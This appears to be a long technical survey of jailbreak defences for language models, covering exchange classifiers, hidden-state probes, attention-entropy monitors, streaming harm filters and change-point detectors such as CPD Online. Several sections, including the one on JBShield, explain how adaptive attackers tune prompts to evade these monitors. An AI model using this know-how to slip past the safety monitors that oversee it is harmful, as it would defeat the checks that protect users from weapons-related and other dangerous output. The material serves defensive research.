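Such disguises can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without a disguise, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this type. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that impair the model less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes, using the whole conversation as context each time. A substituted name is easier to spot alongside the request that set up the substitution, and a request scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting them together.

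Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table compares the older pair with three later designs.

| System | Cost relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
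|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Hidden-state classifier, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reductions in compute are much more certain than the difference in vulnerability rates, which rests on very few events. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, and chance alone would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty rules changed between tests.

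Running two classifiers in sequence saves money because the larger one checks only the traffic that the smaller one flags, which was about 10%. The smaller one can raise many false alarms because only the larger one could cause a refusal. No paid tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

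### Reading the hidden states as the model writes

The cheapest design in the table starts with a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on hidden states. At each token *t*, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long list *h*ₜ and computes a score, which it averages over a window of 16 tokens:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*, and *z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and its 15 neighbours score −2, the average is about −1.4. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.2, so the single high score causes no alarm. If all 16 tokens score 2, the probability is 0.88. Cunningham and colleagues use this 16-token window in training. In operation, they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

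Training such a probe is difficult because each exchange has only one label, and a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag those openings as harmful. The researchers therefore weight each position's error in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ), so a position with an average score of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with −2. Harmless openings then have little influence, and a confident false alarm in a harmless answer is penalised heavily. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and they worked best together.

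On an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate text classifiers.

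In the production design, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.05%, much lower than for most filters tested on public data. But the classifiers cover only a few weapons-related subjects, so this rate doesn't show how often a filter for all harmful content would flag harmless exchanges.

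### Google's probes read the prompt

Google also uses hidden states in production, but its published tests cover only prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. They did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through an answer, and name training on outputs as future work.

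The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts had to work on prompts of nearly a million tokens, where a harmful request might be only a tiny part. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal, as it does with perplexity, so the researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
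|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The existing jailbreaks applied published techniques, such as adding a GCG suffix, to harmful requests, but the results are not broken down by technique. The windowed probe also flagged 6.7% of harmless short questions about security. It cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Sending the 8% of prompts with the probe's least certain results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

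Training an ordinary probe on long prompts gave a similar overall error, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The window avoided most of that compute. A probe monitoring a long answer would have the same dilution problem, which is one reason Anthropic uses a moving average.

### How early a monitor can raise the alarm

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measured detection step by step over the start of the answer. TERM is a defence that adjusts the model's internal calculations as it writes, and its monitor tracks how widely the model spreads its attention. For attention shares *p*ᵢ over *K* earlier tokens, the normalised entropy is

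*H* = −(1 / log *K*) Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

With four tokens, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12. The monitor averages this over the last 16 tokens of the prompt to obtain a baseline for that prompt. As the model writes, it compares the baseline with an average over the latest eight tokens, converts the difference into an activation *η*ₜ between 0 and 1, and accumulates it:

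*C*ₜ = 0.5 *C*ₜ₋₁ + 0.5 *η*ₜ

One high activation raises *C* halfway to 1, and its effect then halves at each step unless more follow.

The researchers switched off TERM's adjustments and ran the monitor on three open models. They used 650 attack prompts from seven families, including 50 with GCG suffixes, and 550 harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. They set thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless training prompts triggered an alarm at any point in 32 steps. Step 1 comes after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything.

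| Share of attack prompts flagged by step | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERM's accumulated signal | 41.8% | 64.9% | 68.9% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| Attention entropy alone | 36.0% | 45.5% | 60.9% | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 4.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.0% |

The accumulated signal falsely flagged 4.4% of held-out harmless prompts. Its advantage over plain attention entropy is mostly speed, since the two are nearly level by step 32. More than half of its detections came at step 1, before there was an answer to examine.

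These figures don't show how early the monitor detects harmful content, because the labels mark attack prompts rather than harmful answers. An alarm at step 4 counts as correct even if the model was about to refuse. Without a defence, the same three models blocked an average of 30–41% of attacks from these seven families, so many of the flagged prompts may have been harmless in practice.

It is also unsettled whether higher or lower values indicate an attack. The results above come from a version that Dang and colleagues aligned with the correct direction. A version that always treated higher values as suspicious caught almost nothing. In a separate test of attention entropy on prompts, many layers distinguished harmful requests from school mathematics almost perfectly, but some did no better than chance at distinguishing them from harmless instructions.

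### Delay, cost and text already on the screen

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that if a filter checks only complete answers, the operator must either hold each answer back until the check is complete or show it immediately and withdraw it if the check fails. For a model that writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a 500-token answer delays the first word by ten seconds. Holding back only 16 tokens delays it by about a third of a second, but the filter must then judge unfinished text.

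Classifiers trained on complete answers tend to react late when they receive partial ones. Li and colleagues therefore built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for each word. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. Their monitor scores each new token and stops the answer after a chosen number of harmful ones. A higher number prevents some false alarms but lets more text through.

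The monitor had an F1 above 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, after reading an average of 18% of each answer. Most of the harmful answers in the data followed harmful prompts, and these averaged about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers, so a user could already have read some of them by then.

Early stopping also avoids generating the rest of the answer. *SentGuard* (2026) checks an answer after each sentence and runs most of each check while the model writes the next sentence. On five benchmarks, stopping at the first unsafe verdict saved an average of between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe answer. An interface could keep the flagged sentence off the screen by releasing each sentence only after its check, but the user would still have the earlier sentences.

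## From 2024: New attacks and attackers who adapt to the filter

A filter that scores well on existing attacks may not keep doing so, for two reasons. First, people invent new kinds of attack, whether or not they know about the filter. Second, attackers adapt to the filter by changing their prompts until they pass. Fresh training data helps with the first problem but less with the second, because attackers can adapt to the updated filter too.

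### What each kind of test can show

In a held-out-attack test, researchers leave one kind of attack out of the training data and measure how much of it the filter catches. This shows whether the filter generalises beyond its training examples. However, the held-out attack is usually already published and may closely resemble others in the training set.

In a test over time, researchers train the filter on attacks up to some date and test it on later ones. The result shows how quickly the filter loses accuracy and how often it needs retraining, if attacks keep changing at about the same pace.

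In an adaptive test, someone tunes new attacks against the finished filter. A successful attack proves that the filter can be beaten, but if every attack fails, a different attacker or one with more computing time might still succeed.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that some new jailbreaks will succeed at first. They tested how well a filter can block other jailbreaks of the same kind after the operator has seen one or a few examples.

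Their method uses a language model to produce more examples. The model receives one successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. The researchers generated 1,000 variants per strategy this way. Some variants failed, including one that should have been a request for help making a bomb but was instead a request for a household device to warn the neighbours of an emergency.

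They compared five defences, each built from the observed jailbreaks, the variants and a set of harmless prompts.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Unfamiliar variants compared with familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 on them | Slightly weaker, but the best of the five |
| Guard with retrieved examples | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five jailbreaks most similar to the new prompt | Slightly weaker |
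| Embedding classifier | Fits logistic regression to their embeddings | Much weaker |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Much weaker |
| Added instructions | A language model writes a safety reminder to append to the prompt | Sometimes stronger |

The test covered six attack strategies, including PAIR and requests written in cipher. For each strategy, familiar attacks used the same version as the observed example, and unfamiliar ones used a modified version, such as a different cipher. With one observed example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unfamiliar ones, averaged over three protected models.

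With no variants, attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard about 12% of the time across both sets, compared with 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Attack success against the embedding classifier fell by only about half. The classifier used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the smallest of the embedding models that Ayub and Majumdar tested. Its weakness on modified attacks fits the earlier finding that such classifiers do best on prompts close to their training data.

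All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system, though the increase was small for the fine-tuned guard. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues note that the guard may have improved partly by learning what WildChat looks like, so the increase in refusals could be larger on other traffic.

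None of the six strategies was a GCG-style suffix search, so it is unclear whether one gibberish suffix would be enough to block others. The approach also depends on the operator noticing the first successful attacks soon after they happen. Letting those attacks succeed may be acceptable if each harmful answer does little damage, but not if one could do serious harm.

### Retraining every week

*JailbreaksOverTime* tests detectors on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts spanning ten months of 2023. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

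They then retrained the detector every week. In one version, people labelled each week's prompts. In the other, the detector labelled them, and the researchers trained the next detector as though all those labels were right. Both versions had a recall of 99.7% over the whole period at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, so human labels added nothing measurable after the first month. The unchanged detector had a recall of 95.8% at the same false-positive rate.

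Self-labelling worked only when the detector started out accurate enough. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, its recall was 97.5%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never updated. The researchers also trained a small classifier on top of an unchanged Llama model, a design close to that of the embedding classifiers. Weekly retraining on its own labels lowered that classifier's recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%.

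The way the researchers built the dataset probably made attacks appear to change more slowly than they would in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from only 76 texts on a jailbreak-sharing website. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring texts that were popular or gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request. A detector retrained every week would therefore often have seen the same jailbreak text before. Real users do reuse popular jailbreaks, but the dataset provides little evidence of how the detector would handle a sudden change of technique.

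To test the detector against a sudden change in attacks, the researchers used two kinds of optimised attack that weren't in the dataset: 1,200 prompts with GCG suffixes and 1,600 from the genetic-algorithm version of AutoDAN. About three-quarters of these prompts produced harmful answers. The retrained detector had become very good at recognising one family of hand-written attacks, but it caught only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

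A second method, active monitoring, did much better because it checks what a prompt does instead of how it looks. It has three steps:

1. A moderation service checks the model's answer, and the process continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak text from the harmful request.
3. The monitor combines the jailbreak text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and tries them on a small model. It raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

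A prompt that works for only one request tends to produce the same kind of harm every time, so it does not reach five kinds. Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, with a false-positive rate of about 1% on the main dataset. Most misses happened because the language model in the second step had trouble separating nonsense text from the request.

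Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the dataset's own jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the retrained detector did. It also acts only after the model has answered. The researchers suggest using it to find new kinds of attack, which people can then review and add to the detector's training data.

### A statistical test for unknown attacks

An operator might also want to know when an unfamiliar kind of attack starts to arrive. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a detector for this called Persist-3. The paper defines a source as one attack method used against one model. Persist-3 monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known source explains the recent ones.

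The method first reduces each prompt's hidden state to at most 32 numbers and measures its Mahalanobis distance, which allows for normal variation, from each known source. It then turns each distance into a p-value by comparing it with the distances of *n* stored calibration prompts from that source:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose the operator has 99 calibration prompts made with GCG, and four of them are at least as far from the GCG average as the new prompt. The p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. If the new prompt also came from GCG, its distance would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. A p-value of 0.05 or less would therefore occur at most 5% of the time.

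Conformal methods provide this guarantee whatever the distribution of the distances. They assume that the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would change no probabilities. This assumption fails if, for example, attackers start running GCG with different settings or on different subjects.

One small p-value can occur by chance, so Persist-3 averages −log *p* over the latest ten prompts for each known source. It raises an alarm if the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the source that best fits the stream, stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. In the main test the threshold was 2.556, so an alarm required a typical p-value below about 0.08 against every known source.

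Qian and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that the alarm condition holds at a given moment when the prompts come from a known source. The proof needs stronger assumptions, namely that the prompts are independent draws from one source and that the operator fixes all settings before the stream begins. With 99 calibration prompts and an average −log *p* of 1, the limit is about 8% per decision, which is too loose to be very useful over a long stream. In practice, the researchers chose the threshold by running the detector on streams from known sources. The detector then raised no false alarms in 1,835 test streams without a change of source.

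A false alarm here means mistaking a known attack for a new one. The guarantee does not cover harmless prompts, because the test streams contained only attack prompts. An operator with ordinary traffic would first need another filter to pick out likely attacks. Prompts are also unlikely to be independent in attacks such as PAIR, where each attempt builds on the last.

The tests used eleven sources, including GCG, and held out each in turn. Each stream switched to the held-out source after 500 prompts from a known one. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches. A comparison method that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but Persist-3 uses only the last 12 prompts, so old traffic stops affecting its decisions sooner. Detection depended almost entirely on how far the new source was from the nearest known one (correlation 0.98), so a new attack that resembles an old one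 will probably go unnoticed. When streams alternated between known and unseen sources every three prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in only 8% of the stretches from unseen sources.

The researchers also added the method to MTK, the hidden-state detector described earlier, and sent every prompt that followed an alarm to stricter review. The share of successful attacks blocked rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with Persist-3 and to 49.7% with the comparison method, but 8–11% more of the prompts in these streams went to review. These figures assume that review always stops the harmful answer.

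### Why a fixed score is a weak obstacle

All of these methods concern attacks that change without regard to the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter has a different problem to solve. An ordinary search looks for a string *x* that makes the model comply. If a filter blocks scores above a threshold *T*, the search has to satisfy two conditions:

the model complies with *x*, and score(*x*) ≤ *T*

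The second condition rules out some strings, but recall on a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence of how long it would take to find one that satisfies both conditions.

How much the filter helps depends on whether the two conditions conflict. If many strings satisfy both, the filter adds little work for the attacker. But if strings that make the model comply also tend to score higher, the search may become slow or fail. There was such a conflict in the perplexity tests, though it was weaker for models that were easier to jailbreak.

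An attacker with a copy of the filter can calculate its scores privately, while one who sees only whether a request was blocked has to send more requests, which a stateful filter might notice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported success rates above 90% against three of the four prompt-injection detectors it tested.

### JBShield broken and replaced

*Revisiting JBShield*, from May 2026, covers both the attack and the response to it. JBShield, a 2025 detector, computes two scores from a model's hidden states, one for harmful content and one for resemblance to a known kind of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even against GCG searches modified to evade it.

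In the re-examination's strongest main test, however, 53.4% of the attack prompts passed the detector and produced a harmful answer. The search had found a candidate prompt for 88 of the 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100. A similar search that ignored the detector succeeded only 6.1% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples left the adaptive attack's success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%. The detector flagged a prompt only when both of its scores were above their thresholds, which relied on the false assumption that an attack would always raise both. In the strongest test, one score was above its threshold for every attack prompt, but the other often was not.

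The replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average hidden state for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones. Earlier research had found that this direction largely controls whether a model refuses, and that GCG suffixes work by weakening it. RTV measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the prompt's hidden states for the last five tokens at each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers.

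For calibration, the researchers used 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. RTV calculates the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to each group and keeps the smaller one:

score(*x*) = min( *d*(*x*, harmless), *d*(*x*, harmful) )

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for both groups together. RTV therefore leaves plain harmful requests to the model's refusal training and flags prompts that resemble neither group. The attacks on JBShield resembled neither group, because they lay between the two at one layer but moved towards the harmful group at a later one.

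RTV's AUROC against these attacks averaged 0.994 over five random choices of calibration prompts. In the main test, it caught all 164 attack prompts at a 5% false-positive rate and 81.1% of them at 1%. The 81.1% figure is imprecise because, with 200 harmless test prompts, a 1% rate means only two false alarms. At the usual threshold, RTV flagged 7% of the harmless prompts. These were tidy written instructions, so the rate could be higher on real traffic.

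RTV did worse than JBShield on several ordinary attacks. The table gives the share of prompts detected, out of 50 for each attack except the first, which had 164.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack on JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
| SAA (random-search suffixes) | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

JBShield had an advantage here, because its developers calibrate it with 30 examples of each kind of attack and assume that the operator knows which kind to expect. RTV had no attack examples, but it matched or slightly beat JBShield on the other five attacks tested, which included translation into Zulu and encoded text.

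The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its features, calibration data and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict of the kind described above, because weakening refusal moves the 15 numbers away from the harmless group but evading RTV requires moving them back.

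With 100 requests, a 7% result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%. The average search used 515 of the 600 steps allowed, so a longer search might succeed more often, although successful searches took only 181 steps on average. RTV's designers also designed the attacks on it, and they tested it on a single model. They did not test it against attacks that change a model's input embeddings instead of its text, which they note other researchers have used to evade detectors that apply Mahalanobis distance directly to hidden states.

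An attacker might not need to adapt to RTV at all. It missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, which nobody had tuned against it.

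## May 2026: Detecting a sustained change inside a single prompt

RTV classifies a prompt by its last five tokens. CPD Online, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented at ICML 2026, processes the whole prompt token by token and looks for the point where an ordinary request ends and an adversarial suffix begins. It mainly targets readable suffixes, which perplexity filters tend to miss. Such a suffix may have no single strange stretch, but its tokens may be slightly harder for the model to predict throughout. CPD Online adds up these small differences and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

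This is a form of change-point detection, the branch of statistics that studies when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. The running sum comes from CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a quality-control method that E. S. Page published in 1954. A machine slightly out of adjustment may never make an obviously bad part, but its small errors are mostly in the same direction, so their sum keeps growing.

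### From uncertainty to a running sum

Perplexity averages surprise, which depends on the token that actually came next. CPD Online uses next-token entropy, the model's uncertainty before it sees that token. If the model gives each token *v* in its vocabulary the probability *p*(*v*) at position *t*, the entropy is

*H*ₜ = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two tokens, and 6.9 if it splits it equally among 1,000. After "The capital of France is", a model gives nearly all the probability to one word, so the entropy is close to 0. If the next word is "seventeen", the surprise is very high, but the entropy at that position is still close to 0. An odd token raises the entropy only at later positions, and only if the model then spreads its probability over more tokens. Like a perplexity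 filter that uses the protected model, the detector adds little computation.

The baseline for normal uncertainty comes from the application's system prompt. CPD Online takes the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens, μ, and then the median distance of those entropies from μ, known as the median absolute deviation. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives a spread, σ, that matches the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Each token in the user's prompt then gets a standardised score:

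*Z*ₜ = (*H*ₜ − μ) / σ

Medians keep a few odd tokens from distorting the baseline. Suppose a short system prompt has entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 9.0. The median is 2.0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.5, so σ is 0.74, and a user token with an entropy of 3.0 scores 1.35. With the mean (3.2) and standard deviation (2.9), the same token would score about −0.1, because the 9.0 raises both.

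The detector adds the scores from left to right, subtracts a constant *k* at each step, and never lets the total fall below zero:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ − *k*), starting from *W*₀ = 0

It raises an alarm at the first token where *W* reaches a threshold *h*. It estimates that the suffix began right after the token where *W* was last zero before the alarm. The table shows two invented prompts with *k* = 0 and *h* = 4.

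| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, sustained change | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Running sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Score, single spike | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 3.5 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| Running sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0 |

In the first prompt, the sum passes 4 at token 8. It was last at zero at token 4, so the detector places the start of the suffix at token 5. In the second, a spike of 3.5 doesn't reach the threshold, and the below-average scores after it bring the sum back to zero. A window of one, two or three tokens would have scored the harmless spike higher than the suffix. A four-token window would have ranked them correctly, but an operator has to choose a window's length in advance, whereas the running sum covers however many tokens the change lasts.

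The constant *k* sets how large a difference must be to count. With *k* at 0.5, the first prompt's sum would reach only 2.1 by token 8 and would not trigger an alarm. The main tests used *k* = 0 and a much higher threshold than this example, 43.9 in the published illustrations for LLaMA-2-7B. If the sum starts at zero, a 20-token suffix would need an average score of about 2.2 to reach that threshold.

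### A test in which perplexity is no help

Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 attack prompts from five families: 200 from GCG, 200 from each of two versions of AutoDAN, 100 from BEAST, a fast search method, and 312 from AdvPrompter, which trains a separate language model to write readable suffixes. They also collected 1,012 harmless prompts from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and OpenOrca, a set of instructions. They chose the harmless prompts so that their perplexities were distributed like those of the attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as guessing.

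They ran the detectors on six open chat models, repeatedly setting the threshold on four-fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest. They compared the detectors with windowed perplexity, trying windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and reporting the one with the best F1 for each model.

| Model | Best window | F1, window | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, window | AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
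| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 tokens | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10 tokens | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 tokens | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 token | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 tokens | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online was clearly ahead on the two LLaMA models. On Vicuna-7B, its F1 was only 0.001 higher and its AUROC was lower, so looking for the single most surprising token worked about as well. On the two Vicuna and two Qwen models, the F1 gap between CPD Online and the best window was smaller than the standard deviation of CPD Online's F1 across the five test portions (0.08 to 0.11).

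F1 also makes these detectors look better than they are. Half the prompts were attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.67, and the useful part of the scale is above that. Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.67 on all six models.

### Where the alarms fall

For LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers also recorded where each detector raised its alarms, using the threshold with the best F1. Of the prompts CPD Online flagged, 79.6% were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, and 20.4% were harmless. It never raised an alarm in the request before the suffix. For windowed perplexity, only 17–46% of the flagged prompts had alarms purely inside the suffix. Many others had an alarm in a window that began in the request and ran into the suffix.

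The error rates can be calculated from these shares and the F1 scores. If 79.6% of flagged prompts were attacks and F1 was 0.82, CPD Online caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. The same calculation for the 15-token window gives about 84% of attacks and a little over 40% of harmless prompts. The improvement is therefore almost entirely in false alarms, but 22% is still far too high for a filter that blocks prompts by itself. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 0.4% of CPD Online's flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms than the harmless prompts in this test, which the researchers chose for their high perplexity.

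The locations are accurate partly because the sum grows slowly. Harmful requests in tests like these are usually a sentence long, and the sum will rarely reach the 43.9 needed for an alarm in one sentence, so an alarm on an attack prompt almost has to fall in the suffix. The 79.6% also describes where the alarm went off, not how close the estimated starting point was to the real one. Locating the attack is still useful to a reviewer, as with the token-labelling method of Hu and colleagues.

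In average traces, the running sum rises abruptly after a GCG suffix begins. With the readable suffixes from AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, it climbs gradually and varies more from prompt to prompt. Readable attacks are therefore harder to detect, because a short suffix may end before the sum reaches the threshold.

### Accumulation matters more than entropy

CPD Online differs from a perplexity window by using entropy instead of surprise and a running sum instead of a window. The researchers tested all four combinations on LLaMA-2-7B to separate the effects of these two differences.

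| Method | F1, surprise | F1, entropy | AUROC, surprise | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.706 |

Replacing the window with a running sum raised F1 by 0.14 for surprise and 0.12 for entropy. A better window length would not have closed the gap, because the best one for surprise, 15 tokens, reached an F1 of only 0.737. The choice of signal made less difference, with surprise scoring about 0.06 higher than entropy on this model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because they could give it a baseline from the system prompt, which they say surprise doesn't allow. The result suggests that how the older perplexity filters combined their scores hurt their performance more than what they measured did.

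Raising *k* to 0.5 lowered F1 on every model except Qwen2.5-14B, where it hardly changed, and put CPD Online well behind the best window on both Vicuna models (0.71 and 0.70, against 0.77). Lowering *k* to −0.5 gave the best F1 on all six models, including 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. Page's method doesn't normally allow a negative *k*, because a value of −0.5 adds half a point for every token even when nothing has changed.

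One possible explanation is that user prompts tend to have lower entropy than system prompts, in which case a negative *k* only corrects the baseline. Another is that the attack prompts were longer than the harmless ones. The researchers matched the two groups on perplexity but not on length, and a negative *k* directly raises the scores of longer prompts.

Long prompts could cause false alarms even with *k* at 0. If a harmless prompt has independent scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its running sum has about a 50% chance of reaching 43.9 within roughly 1,500 tokens. People who paste long documents into a chatbot would often set off such a detector, unless the operator raised *k* or made the threshold depend on length.

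### Unfamiliar attacks and difficult harmless text

The researchers tested CPD Online on new kinds of attack by setting the threshold on some families and measuring performance on one they had left out. With *k* at 0, its average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many families were in the pool. The best window scored slightly higher each time, at 0.47 to 0.51. With *k* at −0.5, CPD Online scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the best window.

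The scores fell so far partly because each test contained only one attack family. With 200 attacks and all 1,012 harmless prompts, a detector that caught 85% of attacks and flagged 22% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of about 0.57 without having become less accurate. The researchers also picked the best window for each test after seeing the results, which favoured the window scores. Even so, the advantage on familiar attacks largely disappeared on unfamiliar ones at the standard setting.

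CPD Online did better with harmless text that looks improbable. In a separate set with 724 attacks, the researchers chose harmless prompts with perplexities around one, two and three times those of the readable attacks, and reset the thresholds each time. The 15-token window's false-positive rate rose from 37% to 49% and then 99%, while CPD Online's fell from 29% to 20% and then 18%. CPD Online still caught 83–84% of attacks. The researchers suggest this is because difficult harmless text has high uncertainty throughout, without the shift that a suffix causes. Such text caused many of the early perplexity filters' false alarms.

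In a smaller comparison, CPD Online scored an F1 of 0.82 against 0.78 for SPD, a trained detector from 2025. On the attack data released with SPD, the scores were 0.98 and 0.90, so changing the prompts affected F1 more than changing the detector.

### A first stage for LLaMA Guard

CPD Online needs little compute but raises many false alarms, so it is well suited to choosing which prompts a more compute-intensive classifier should check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with the first two versions of Meta's LLaMA Guard, which took about half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. The system runs LLaMA Guard only if a prompt's CPD Online score passes a threshold, and flags the prompt only if LLaMA Guard then classifies it as unsafe.

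The test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were suffix attacks. The harmless prompts' perplexities were again raised to about three times those of the readable attacks. The table compares running the guard on every prompt with running it only on prompts flagged by CPD Online or by the best perplexity window.

| Guard | Gate | F1 | Attacks caught | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
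| Version 1 | None | 0.81 | 85% | 0% |
| Version 1 | CPD Online | 0.82 | 82% | 42.2% |
| Version 1 | 5-token window | 0.81 | 83% | 18.2% |
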